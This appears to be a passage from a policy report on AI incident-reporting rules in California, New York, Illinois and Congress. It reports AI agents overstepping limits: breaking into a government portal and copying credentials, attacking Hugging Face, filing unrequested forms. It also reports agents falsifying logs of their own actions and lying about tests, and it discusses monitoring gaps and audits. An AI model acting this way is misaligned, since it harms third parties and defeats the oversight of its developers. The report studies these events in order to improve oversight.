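The cause of the applications is uncertain too. Hoefer links them to a test in which a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form, could not load it, and submitted the real form instead. But izvestia.kiev.ua's *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок*, relaying Bloomberg, attributes them to the Haiku test that produced the police tip. Anthropic described a separate test in which Haiku was told to stop before the final step of a form but submitted it several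 times because it expected another confirmation page.

Anthropic could settle which account is correct, but its report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), does not name the organizations involved. The company says this is partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. A legislator would want to know the answer because a practice form that fails to load needs a different fix from instructions that failed to forbid submissions.

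### Three intervals

The table separates the May application from the August batch. It uses August 15 for OpenAI's "mid-August", so two of the Medicare figures could be off by a few days. The ranges for the visa applications run from the last to the first day of the month.

| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police tip | Visa application, May | Visa applications, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | June 18 | July 18 | May, day not public | August, days not public |
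| Detection | Mid-August | September 28 | Not public | Not public |
| Notice to the affected body | September 10 | October 7 | October 8 | October 8 |
| Publication | September 24 | October 9 | October 9 | October 9 |
| *Occurrence to detection* | About 58 days | 72 days | Unknown | Unknown |
| *Detection to notice* | About 26 days | 9 days | Unknown | Unknown |
| *Notice to publication* | 14 days | 2 days | 1 day | 1 day |
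| *Occurrence to notice* | 84 days | 81 days | 130 to 160 days | 38 to 68 days |

Detection took up about 69% of the time before notice in the Medicare case and 89% in the Philadelphia case. If the 19 applications date from August 2025, the State Department learned of them more than 13 months later.

The OpenAI model had retrieved credentials from the Medicare portal, and because of the delay, Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, went 84 days without a warning to change them. OpenAI also lost a chance to tighten its tests before July 11, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. If Anthropic had noticed the May visa application within a few weeks, it might have prevented the other 19.

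### What a reporting clock can and cannot fix

If a law had required notice within 15 days of discovery, the limit in California's SB 53, OpenAI would have had to notify Services Australia by about August 30, 11 days sooner than it did. Anthropic would have met the deadline for the Philadelphia tip with six days to spare, even though the police heard nothing for 81 days. SB 53 would probably not have covered these incidents, since nobody was hurt.

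A shorter time limit would not help much more. If each company had notified the agency on the day it found the problem, Services Australia would still have waited about 58 days and the Philadelphia police 72. A time limit that runs from discovery does not shorten the wait before discovery, and it never starts if the developer doesn't read its logs.

Lawmakers could instead count the reporting period from when an incident occurs. OpenAI's notice would then have been due on July 3 and Anthropic's on August 2. Both companies would have missed these deadlines by a wide margin, and slow detection would count as a failure under the law.

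But neither company knew about its incident when the notice would have been due, so neither could have complied. A careful developer whose model hid its actions would be in the same position as one that wasn't watching. The rule could also discourage companies from searching old records, because any incident they found that was more than 15 days old would be evidence that they had already broken the law. That would do more harm than good, since OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion this way, and so did Anthropic with most of its cases.

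A better approach is to keep the notification deadline that runs from discovery and add a duty to check logs. A law could, for example, require developers to check within 14 days the logs of any agent that can reach the internet, and to notify affected bodies within 15 days of finding an incident. If the check had caught the intrusion, Services Australia would have heard by July 17 at the latest, after 29 days instead of 84. The police would have heard by August 16. Developers can comply with this rule because they can always check their logs, even if they can't know in advance what the logs contain.

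OpenAI's later experience suggests that faster detection is feasible. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said in October that the company now monitors models in real time during training tests, and an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that this monitoring let OpenAI alert the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. This is a single case from the company's own testimony.

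A monitoring duty would have to cover tests in which models are allowed to use the internet, as well as tests in which they are not. Anthropic began its review in July with cybersecurity tests, in which it had meant to switch off internet access. It only later extended the review to tests in which it had deliberately given models web access, such as the one that produced the police tip. If the 2026 dates are right, a model filed the 19 visa applications after the review had begun. An alarm for forbidden internet use might have missed the police tip, because Haiku was allowed to browse and its instructions did not forbid submitting forms.

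Developers also have to keep the logs long enough to search them. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, the record of June 18 would have been gone by July 18, about four weeks before its staff found the intrusion. OpenAI is now checking activity back to November 2025, while Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Under the voluntary federal guidance of October 2026, developers should keep logs that are hard to tamper with. This matters because some agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified records of their own actions.

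### The Australian hearing of October 6

On October 6, Kwon appeared in Sydney before the Australian Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, 110 days after the Medicare breach but only 12 days after Albanese announced it. Members of the US Congress had got little information from OpenAI in the seven weeks after it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had waited more than three weeks after finding the breach before giving notice because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Asked why it had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. He called this "not good enough" and promised that OpenAI would in future notify affected parties even if it did not fully understand what had happened.

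Both explanations are useful to anyone drafting a law. OpenAI's wish to establish the facts first is a reason to require the short early notice that Wei and Heim suggested. A company that doesn't know whom to call needs a named office to contact, since an email to a general inbox can meet a deadline without reaching anyone who can act on it.

More importantly, Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. If so, the Australian government could not have relied on its own defenses to detect the breach, and the committee would not have known to ask about it. Kwon suggested that Australian organizations invest more in protecting their websites, which seems sensible but shifts some of the cost of a developer's failed test onto the public.

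OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear at the hearing. In his reported answers, Kwon said "people" at the company had chosen whom to contact, but he did not name them or say whether anyone had argued for telling the government sooner. An employee who had done so could tell the committee, but would be taking a risk. OpenAI has never given a more exact date of discovery than mid-August.

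The committee also could not check how many incidents there had been. Kwon said OpenAI had found no cases involving Australian websites beyond those already public, but its review was still under way. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified that his company had looked for similar breaches in Australia and found none. By then, Anthropic had known about the Philadelphia tip for eight days. It told the police the next day. Orr's answer could still be accurate, because the question was about Australia.

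Australian authorities could also test OpenAI's account through a forensic investigation of the portal, which the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, was helping with. At the time of the hearing, the government was considering whether the hack had broken Australian law and whether to make reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents mandatory. OpenAI told the committee it would welcome mandatory reporting, and Kwon said it would set "clear expectations" where the company had been trying to devise its own standard.

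## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315

On January 1, 2027, New York and Illinois will join California in requiring frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Both states will give developers 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California. From 2028, Illinois will also require the largest developers to undergo an independent audit every year.

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that takes effect differs from the one the legislature passed in June 2025, so many published descriptions of the law are out of date. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the June bill in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would rewrite it. She signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The final text, which the New York State Senate publishes, repeals the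 earlier provisions and follows California's SB 53 closely, often word for word.

### Who must register and report

The RAISE Act uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations for a frontier developer and $500 million in annual revenue for a large one. It applies to any frontier model that someone develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York, so it can cover companies with no office in the state. Accredited New York universities doing academic research are exempt.

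Every frontier developer must report incidents. Large ones must also publish a safety framework, send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, and register. California has no register. In New York, a large developer may not operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, which names its significant owners and three people the state can contact. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. Smaller frontier developers and companies that ignore the rule won't be on it, but a legislator could at least ask why a well-known company is missing.

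The fine for not registering is $1,000 a day. A company that didn't register for a year would owe $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a large developer. The state Attorney General can seek higher penalties for hiding an incident, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but only from large developers, and private parties can't sue.

Reports go to a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) inside the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Large developers will share its costs. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the office's first full-time hire on September 21, little more than three months before the law takes effect. The registration portal opened on November 10.

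### A clock that starts with a reasonable belief

A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Including reasonable belief was a concession to the legislature. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely happened.

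In the example from the discussion of SB 53, an engineer notices on March 10 that a model has been hiding its actions, and the safety team concludes on April 2 that this raised catastrophic risk. In California, the report could be due on March 25 or April 17. In New York, if the facts of March 10 were enough for a reasonable belief, the report is due on March 13, and the company can't postpone it by continuing to investigate. Lawyers could still argue whether one engineer's knowledge counts as the company's. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises staff to record when they learned the relevant facts, and such a record would also help the state show that a report was late.

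As in California, the developer must also notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains that this notice does not replace the 72-hour report. The report must contain the same four facts as California's. The act does not require the developer to notify the organization whose systems its model entered, which was the notice that Services Australia and the Philadelphia police were waiting for.

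### One intrusion under old and new rules

Suppose a developer asks an agent to collect prices from public websites. Without help, the agent finds a flaw in a freight company's servers, uses it to break in, and copies staff passwords. The intrusion hurts nobody, but the developer's engineers conclude that the model could do serious damage elsewhere.

California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same four ways, and this case meets none of them, so neither state requires a report. The agent did not touch any model weights, cause a catastrophe or deceive its developer. The developer lost control of it, but nobody was hurt. A higher risk of serious harm is not enough by itself under either law.

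The answer can change if the agent also deletes the log entries that the developer's monitors read. If that deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer must report to both New York and California. A developer that understood all this on February 1, 2027, would have until February 4 to report to New York and until February 16 to report to California. Illinois would probably treat both versions of the incident as those states do, since it modeled its law on theirs.

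New York's original bill would have required a report even without the deception. The San Francisco Public Press reported in 2025 that an incident was reportable if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and a spokesman for the bill's Senate author said this could include events that had not yet led to harm. A law firm's January 2026 article in National Law Review lists critical failures of technical controls among the reportable incidents, a category that fits the freight company case well.

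New York's legislators therefore got the deadline they wanted but not the trigger. I think the trigger mattered more. For intrusions like those of 2026, the state would have learned more from a 15-day deadline with the old trigger than from a 72-hour deadline that never starts.

The new office, DIGIT, may be able to recover some of what the legislature gave up. The act lets it consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, including information about what happened after a critical safety incident. DIGIT could use this power to ask for causes and fixes, which the initial report doesn't cover. It might even try to require reports of near misses, though a developer could argue in court that this rewrote the legislature's definition.

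### What reaches legislators in Albany

Incident reports and the summaries of risk from internal use are exempt from New York's public records law. From January 1, 2028, the office must produce an annual report with anonymized totals of the incidents it has reviewed and any recommended changes to the law. The report goes to the governor and eight legislators: the majority and minority leaders of each chamber, and the chair and senior minority member of one technology committee in each. Because the minority party gets its own copy, the majority can't set the report aside unnoticed. But an incident in January 2027 won't appear in the report for about a year, and then only as part of a total.

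DIGIT may also pass individual reports to "other governmental entities". Unlike California's law, New York's does not name the legislature as a possible recipient, so a committee chair who wanted a report would have to argue that the legislature is such an entity. New York's rule is more permissive in two other ways. It expressly lets DIGIT share the summaries of internal use, which California's provision on sharing leaves out. DIGIT may also weigh the risk to trade secrets before sharing a report but, unlike Cal OES, is not required to.

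New York and California can both let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting standard instead of the state's own. But New York requires developers who do so to send DIGIT a copy of each report when they send it to the federal government, another difference that could matter more in the long run.

States may find it easier to share reports because New York put its AI office inside a financial regulator. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports over a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Officials could then compare what a developer told each state and notice any discrepancies.

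### Employees have to rely on the Labor Law

The final RAISE Act contains no whistleblower protection. According to National Law Review, the previous text banned retaliation against employees who told the developer or the Attorney General about activities that might pose an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm. If that account is correct, the 2026 rewrite removed the ban. Unlike California's law, the act also doesn't require an anonymous reporting channel for staff.

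People who work in New York lose less than it appears, because Section 740 of the state's Labor Law already protects workers in every industry who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger does not have to be unlawful or catastrophic. The section also covers former employees and individual contractors. Workers may report to a supervisor or a public body, including Congress, state legislatures and their individual members. Before going to a public body, a worker must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, unless the danger is imminent and serious. The section does not protect disclosures to journalists.

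In New York, the contractor who found that an unreleased model helped with a dangerous pathogen could take her findings to a state senator and sue if the developer ended her contract, because she had already told her manager. The engineer who expected 49 deaths would not have to estimate the number of deaths to qualify for protection.

From January, the RAISE Act will also expand what these workers can report. A developer that hides a critical safety incident will be breaking New York law, so an employee who reveals it can rely on the first half of section 740 without having to prove any danger.

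The main weakness of relying on New York employment law is that it probably doesn't protect engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many frontier developers do most of their work. A ban on retaliation in the RAISE Act itself might have protected them, since the act applies to models that operate in New York wherever their developers are.

### The Attorney General asks for tips

On September 17, 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged workers who knew of dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development to report it to the state (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). They can file complaints through a confidential portal. Her alert creates no new protection for these workers, who still depend on section 740 or a similar law where they work.

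The RAISE Act was not yet in force, so James cited existing laws. According to Mondaq, these include New York's data security statute, the SHIELD Act, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids unauthorized access to computers. The federal law obviously fits agents that break into other companies' systems, but it mostly punishes intentional acts, and a developer would say it never meant its agent to break in. A tip about what managers knew beforehand could decide such a case.

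No enforcement action has been publicly traced to the portal. On November 17 James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) mentions the call for whistleblowers but no case that came from it. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) mentions no such case either, and notes that the unit was still hiring lawyers. Ten weeks is a short time for a confidential investigation, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence of how many people have used the portal.

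### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). The Illinois Attorney General, who can investigate developers, therefore gets the report directly, whereas New York's Attorney General has to wait for DIGIT to pass it on. Large developers must also send the emergency management agency regular summaries of risk from internal use.

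Unlike New York, Illinois put employee protection into its AI law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the act creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise AI safety concerns. These provisions and the duty to disclose information to the state take effect on January 1, 2027. The duties to maintain a safety framework and undergo audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

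| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits in 2028 |
| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours |
| Who receives it | Cal OES | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Employee protection in the law itself | Yes, in two tiers | No | Yes |
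| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' compliance, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Before that, New York's RAISE Act as introduced would have required large developers to hire outside auditors, but an amendment removed the requirement before the bill passed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York's new research center at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. But a framework only describes what a company has promised to do, and experts need access to the company's records to find out whether it did.

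### What an audit can find, and what it can miss

An auditor can find problems that nobody inside the company has noticed, which company reports and whistleblowers cannot reveal. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to running a monitoring tool on every session in which an agent can reach the internet. After a software update, the tool silently skips 1% of them. Nobody at the company notices, so the developer reports nothing and no employee comes forward. An auditor who looks for the tool's records of 200 of these sessions, chosen at random, has a 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, chance of finding at least one that was skipped. The auditor can then ask for all the skipped sessions, which may include an intrusion.

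Audits can also uncover problems that employees know about but haven't reported. An engineer who is too worried about her job to contact the Attorney General may still answer an auditor's direct question truthfully. An auditor who compares the company's internal incident log with its reports to the state could find events that should be in both but appear in only one.

Random samples are far worse at finding rare events than at finding broken systems. If one session in a million contains an intrusion and the monitoring tool otherwise works, a sample of 200 sessions would catch that intrusion about once in 5,000 audits. Anthropic had to search 481 million transcripts to find its handful of cases. A monitor that fails just after an annual audit could also stay broken until the next one.

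The auditor depends on the developer, which hires it and supplies the records. The auditor may want to be hired again, and the developer's agents may have falsified the records. The developer could also try to limit the audit, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood's inquiry. Illinois at least makes the audit compulsory and sets rules on what auditors may see, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. But the state will not learn much from even a thorough compliance audit if the developer committed to little in its framework.

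Large US companies undergo annual financial audits under detailed professional standards, yet employees exposed more of the frauds in Dyck, Morse and Zingales' study than auditors did. Illinois was therefore wise to protect employees as well.

Audits may still give legislators more information than incident reports do. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026), written before the bill became law, says that developers must publish redacted audit reports and send copies to the emergency agency and the Attorney General. If so, Illinois legislators could read a named company's results as soon as they were published, while legislators in California and New York would have to wait for an anonymized total.

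### Open models and widely used agents

All three laws focus on a few companies. The San Francisco Public Press counted five in 2025 that met California's thresholds, which New York shares: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that this focus leaves out much of the danger. They wrote the paper for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab to accompany a memo on New York's new rules.

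Matias and Zhang give the example of a computer worm that University of Toronto researchers demonstrated in June 2026. It ran on publicly available AI models and adapted its strategy as it spread between devices. A model that runs on an ordinary computer may have taken far less than 10^26 operations to train, in which case no state would receive a report about it. Matias and Zhang add that hundreds of thousands of agent tools were in circulation by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded ones could operate in unconstrained environments. They would judge risk by how autonomous a system is, where people deploy it and which tools it can use.

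Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, create a second gap even when they are large enough to count. Suppose a small firm downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it to manage hospital schedules, and the resulting agent cancels operations and injures patients. The firm is not a frontier developer, because that status under the RAISE Act depends on how much computing power the firm itself used to train the model. The original developer may owe a report, but it can't see what happens on someone else's computers. Hochul anticipated part of this problem in a memo quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She wrote that a developer reporting on a model modified by an outsider could describe the limits of its knowledge. This is fair to the developer but leaves the state with a nearly empty report. Matias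 and Zhang want reporting to span the whole supply chain, which would include the firm that ran the agent.

They also doubt that the reports will be reliable. There are no agreed standards for describing AI incidents or analyzing them afterward, and they warn that developers train some models in ways that reward the models for misleading testers and investigators. They write that the RAISE Act requires regular audits, which the final text does not, but the argument about computing thresholds still applies to that text.

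Even so, there is a good case for starting with the largest developers. They build the most capable models and can afford the staff to investigate when something goes wrong. Supporters of the Illinois bill said it would spare makers of basic chatbots and office tools the paperwork, according to Hoodline. Starting with the largest developers would also keep the reports manageable for DIGIT, which made its first full-time hire in September. It could get to know five companies well, but it could not follow up incidents from hundreds of thousands of agent tools.

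Extending the law to more companies would also do little good unless the definition of a reportable incident changes. California's definition did not cover the Hugging Face breach, even though the state's law covers OpenAI. If New York applied the same definition to every firm that runs an agent, it would still hear about very few of their incidents. I would change the definition first. In the meantime, DIGIT could invite voluntary reports from firms that run agents on open models. The act already lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident, but only if it involves a frontier model, so the operator of an agent built on a smaller model has no official place in New York to report what went wrong.

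## Federal incident reporting: bills in Congress and the White House's demand

State incident reports go to agencies that may keep them from legislators. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require developers of dangerous models to report incidents to the Commerce Department, which would then have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs, within 48 hours in the gravest cases. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in June, a few weeks before the Hugging Face breach.

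### What Moran's bill would make reportable

Commerce would have 180 days after the bill's enactment to decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The bill sets no computing threshold, and Commerce would have to give particular weight to what a model can do. The law could also apply to a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model, if the changes push the model over Commerce's threshold.

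The duty might not cover a developer's newest unreleased models, because it applies only to models that Commerce has designated, and Commerce can't designate a model it doesn't know exists. To cover such models, its regulation would have to designate in advance every model that meets some general test.

A developer would have to report any of these:

- A model attempts to evade human oversight, deceive evaluators or operators, get around safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access to systems.
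- Someone steals or gains access to model weights, or makes a credible attempt to, or a model tries to copy weights out on its own.
- A model has capabilities that could materially help attacks on important software or infrastructure.
- A model shows, "when unprompted", that it can materially speed up or automate AI research, and the developer has reason to expect serious consequences for security or safety.
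- A model could give serious help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.
- One of these events nearly happened, would have posed a serious risk, and failed to happen only through luck or an outsider's actions.
- Anything else that Commerce adds by regulation.

Three of these items concern capabilities, which a developer would have to report even if nobody had ever misused the model. Wei and Heim would call them hazards, and the state laws do not require incident reports about them. The item on AI research would also give Congress part of what Senator Banks asked the Treasury Secretary for in August. But it covers only "unprompted" work, and models usually do research because somebody asks them to, so a developer whose model had automated a great deal of work could say that it had nothing to report under this item.

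Under the first item in Moran's bill, a company would have to report when testers catch an unreleased model faking a safety check, provided Commerce had designated the model. The bill's exception for tests is narrower than California's. It applies only if the behavior came solely from a test designed to provoke it, the model was not in production use, and the behavior doesn't indicate how the model would act once deployed. OpenAI would have struggled to fit the Hugging Face breach into that exception, because its agents did much that the test was never meant to provoke.

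However, the first item has no severity threshold. A coding agent that lies about having run a test has deceived its operator, and a large developer might see that thousands of times a month. The bill directs Commerce to minimize undue burden but doesn't clearly let it exempt trivial cases. Congress could fix this by asking for periodic totals of minor deceptions and individual reports of serious ones.

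### From a test result to ten members of Congress

Suppose the bill is in force, and a developer's testers confirm on March 1 that an unreleased model can find and combine flaws in the control software that many water utilities use. Nobody has attacked a utility. California and New York would not require an incident report, because the model has neither hurt anyone nor deceived its developer.

Under Moran's bill, the developer must report to Commerce by March 8, seven days after it knows or reasonably believes that it has something to report. The report must describe the capability, when the developer discovered it, any known safeguard failure, and the national security implications. The developer must send updates as it learns more and explain how it is reducing the risk.

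If the report describes an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, for example because some customers already have access to the model, Commerce must set a shorter deadline for the developer. Commerce must also inform Congress within 48 hours of receiving the report. It notifies the Speaker of the House, the House minority leader, the two Senate leaders, and the chairs of six committees: House Science, House Energy and Commerce, House Intelligence, Senate Commerce, Senate Energy, and Senate Intelligence.

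If the model is still confined to the company, the risk may not count as imminent, and it is unclear whether Commerce must tell Congress about the developer's first report. The bill gives Commerce 30 days to inform Congress of reports "submitted under paragraph (2)", which in that part of the bill covers supplemental reports. On a literal reading, Commerce would have to tell Congress only about later updates. The drafters may have meant the list of reportable activity, which is also a paragraph (2), and in that case the ten officials would hear by April 7. Moran's press release, which Capitol Releases carries, says that the 48-hour rule covers evidence that a model can improve itself, but under the bill's text this is true only if the risk is imminent or ongoing.

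Even with that corrected, this would be the most direct legal route from a developer's test results to legislators in any of the American laws and bills discussed so far, but it has limits. Commerce must "inform" the officials of a report, which might mean phoning them rather than sending a copy. The report must include the date of discovery but not the date of the event, so unless Commerce asks for both, Congress could not work out how long the developer took to notice. The list of officials also includes committee chairs but not ranking minority members. When one party controls both chambers, as Democrats will from January 2027, it holds eight of the ten places.

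The bill gives Commerce much stronger powers than California gave Cal OES. Commerce could inspect records, issue subpoenas and fine a developer up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. A developer that hid a reportable event for 30 days after the deadline could owe $60 million.

In return, developers would get a broad safe harbor. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer in court, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. Agencies could still use the information to enforce the reporting duty or to prevent a risk to the public, and anyone could sue using evidence obtained independently.

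I think the protection in court is a reasonable way to encourage candor, since a plaintiff or prosecutor can still demand the company's original records. The ban on using reports "to regulate" is harder to defend. If ten reports showed the same flaw in how a developer contains its agents, an agency would want to require a fix. The exception for preventing risks might allow that, but the developer's lawyers would surely contest it.

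### The FRONTIER Act

The second House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), stays closer to the state laws. Its lead sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill uses California's list of four critical safety incidents but drops the injury requirement from two of them, so losing control of a frontier model or unauthorized access to its weights would be reportable even if nobody got hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the four triggers require no harm.

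Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. A June draft of the proposal allowed 15 days. OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so its report would have been due on July 23, the day the sponsors introduced the bill. The bill would also require a report of the freight company intrusion in the earlier example, which neither California nor New York law covers.

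Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Large developers would also send regular summaries of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, as they do in California. State attorneys general could opt in to receive both the reports and the summaries, and could sue a developer that broke the rules. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation per day.

Congress would get much less information, receiving only an annual report of anonymized totals from January 2028. A state attorney general would therefore know more about individual incidents than a United States senator. The bill makes an exception for emergencies. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and must send a copy of any such order to four congressional committees within three days. Lawmakers would therefore learn quickly about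 incidents in which the government intervened, but not about a near catastrophe in which it decided not to.

The bill's audit provisions go further than Illinois'. Each year, a large developer, defined as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would hire an independent auditor to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also hire a verification organization, licensed by Commerce, to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, so following a weak framework would not be enough to pass.

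The organization would report at least every six months, to Commerce and the developer at the same time, which would give the developer less chance to soften the findings. Commerce could order an extra assessment after a critical safety incident. The developer would still choose and pay the organization, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether these organizations were really independent. Developers would have to publish redacted versions of the audits and assessments. Most members of Congress would probably learn more from these than from the incident totals, because each would concern a named company.

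### What the states would lose

The FRONTIER Act would preempt, or override, some state AI laws. Its sponsors want to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. No state could adopt or enforce a law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting to any government body. A state might argue that "new" exempts existing laws, but the ban on enforcing such laws, as well as adopting them, suggests that it covers existing ones. If it does, developers could stop sending incident reports to California, New York and Illinois.

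State legislators would lose more than state attorneys general, who could opt in to the federal reports. The bill doesn't give state legislatures access to those reports, and California would have no incident reports left to include in its annual summary.

The bill would leave in place generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. Bonta's suit against OpenAI rests on such laws, so it could probably continue, and so could New York's section 740. California's ban on retaliation would probably survive too, because employee protection is not one of the three areas the bill preempts. But the bill itself would not protect employees in other states. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft included whistleblower protections and a three-year preemption clause. By July the protections were gone and the preemption had no end date. Unless Congress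 also passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, it would create a federal reporting duty without protecting the people best placed to reveal a breach.

Neither bill has come near a vote. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows that Moran's bill, H.R. 9477, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on June 25 with no other sponsor. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that H.R. 9925 went to the same committee and the science committee on July 23, with three sponsors from each party. The first record ends on July 20 and the second in early September, but Tam's overview still listed mandatory federal reporting among unpassed proposals in late November. Like the whistleblower bill, both will expire with this Congress. The FRONTIER Act looks easier to revive under Democratic control because half its sponsors are Democrats.

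### The White House demands disclosure

In October 2026 the White House demanded incident reports without waiting for a statute. Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of federal officials, on October 4. Days later, after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications, the task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. It called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios report. The report mentioned no way of checking compliance and no penalty for failing to disclose incidents.

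*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The warning's practical meaning is unclear because no statute requires these reports, and the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary. A developer that wants federal contracts may comply anyway, but it would have to guess what counts as an incident and how quickly it must report one to meet the demand for "immediately".

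Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting in mid-October. According to Hoefer, the task force also assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering, to work out how developers should tell the government about breaches, hacks and other incidents. Two days after the meeting, the task force's head, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, named incident reporting a central priority. The task force is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

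Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, wants more than reports. He told CNBC that "we're not just going to sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for their own work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify compliance. Auditors could find incidents a company had missed, but if they reported only to the board, the government would depend on the board to learn about them.

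As of early December, the administration does not appear to have published Michael's process or opened a dedicated reporting channel. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from a software company, says the task force urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. If that is right, the administration wants a safe harbor somewhat like the one in Moran's bill. But a request to agencies can't bind a court or a state attorney general, so a cautious company lawyer might still advise against a candid report. The task force has 120 days to send its recommendations to the president, so they are due in February 2027.

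In their reported statements, the officials did not promise Congress any of the reports. A committee that wanted to know what developers had told the administration would have to ask, as Banks did about unreleased models.

### The key practices of NIST, the NSA and CISA

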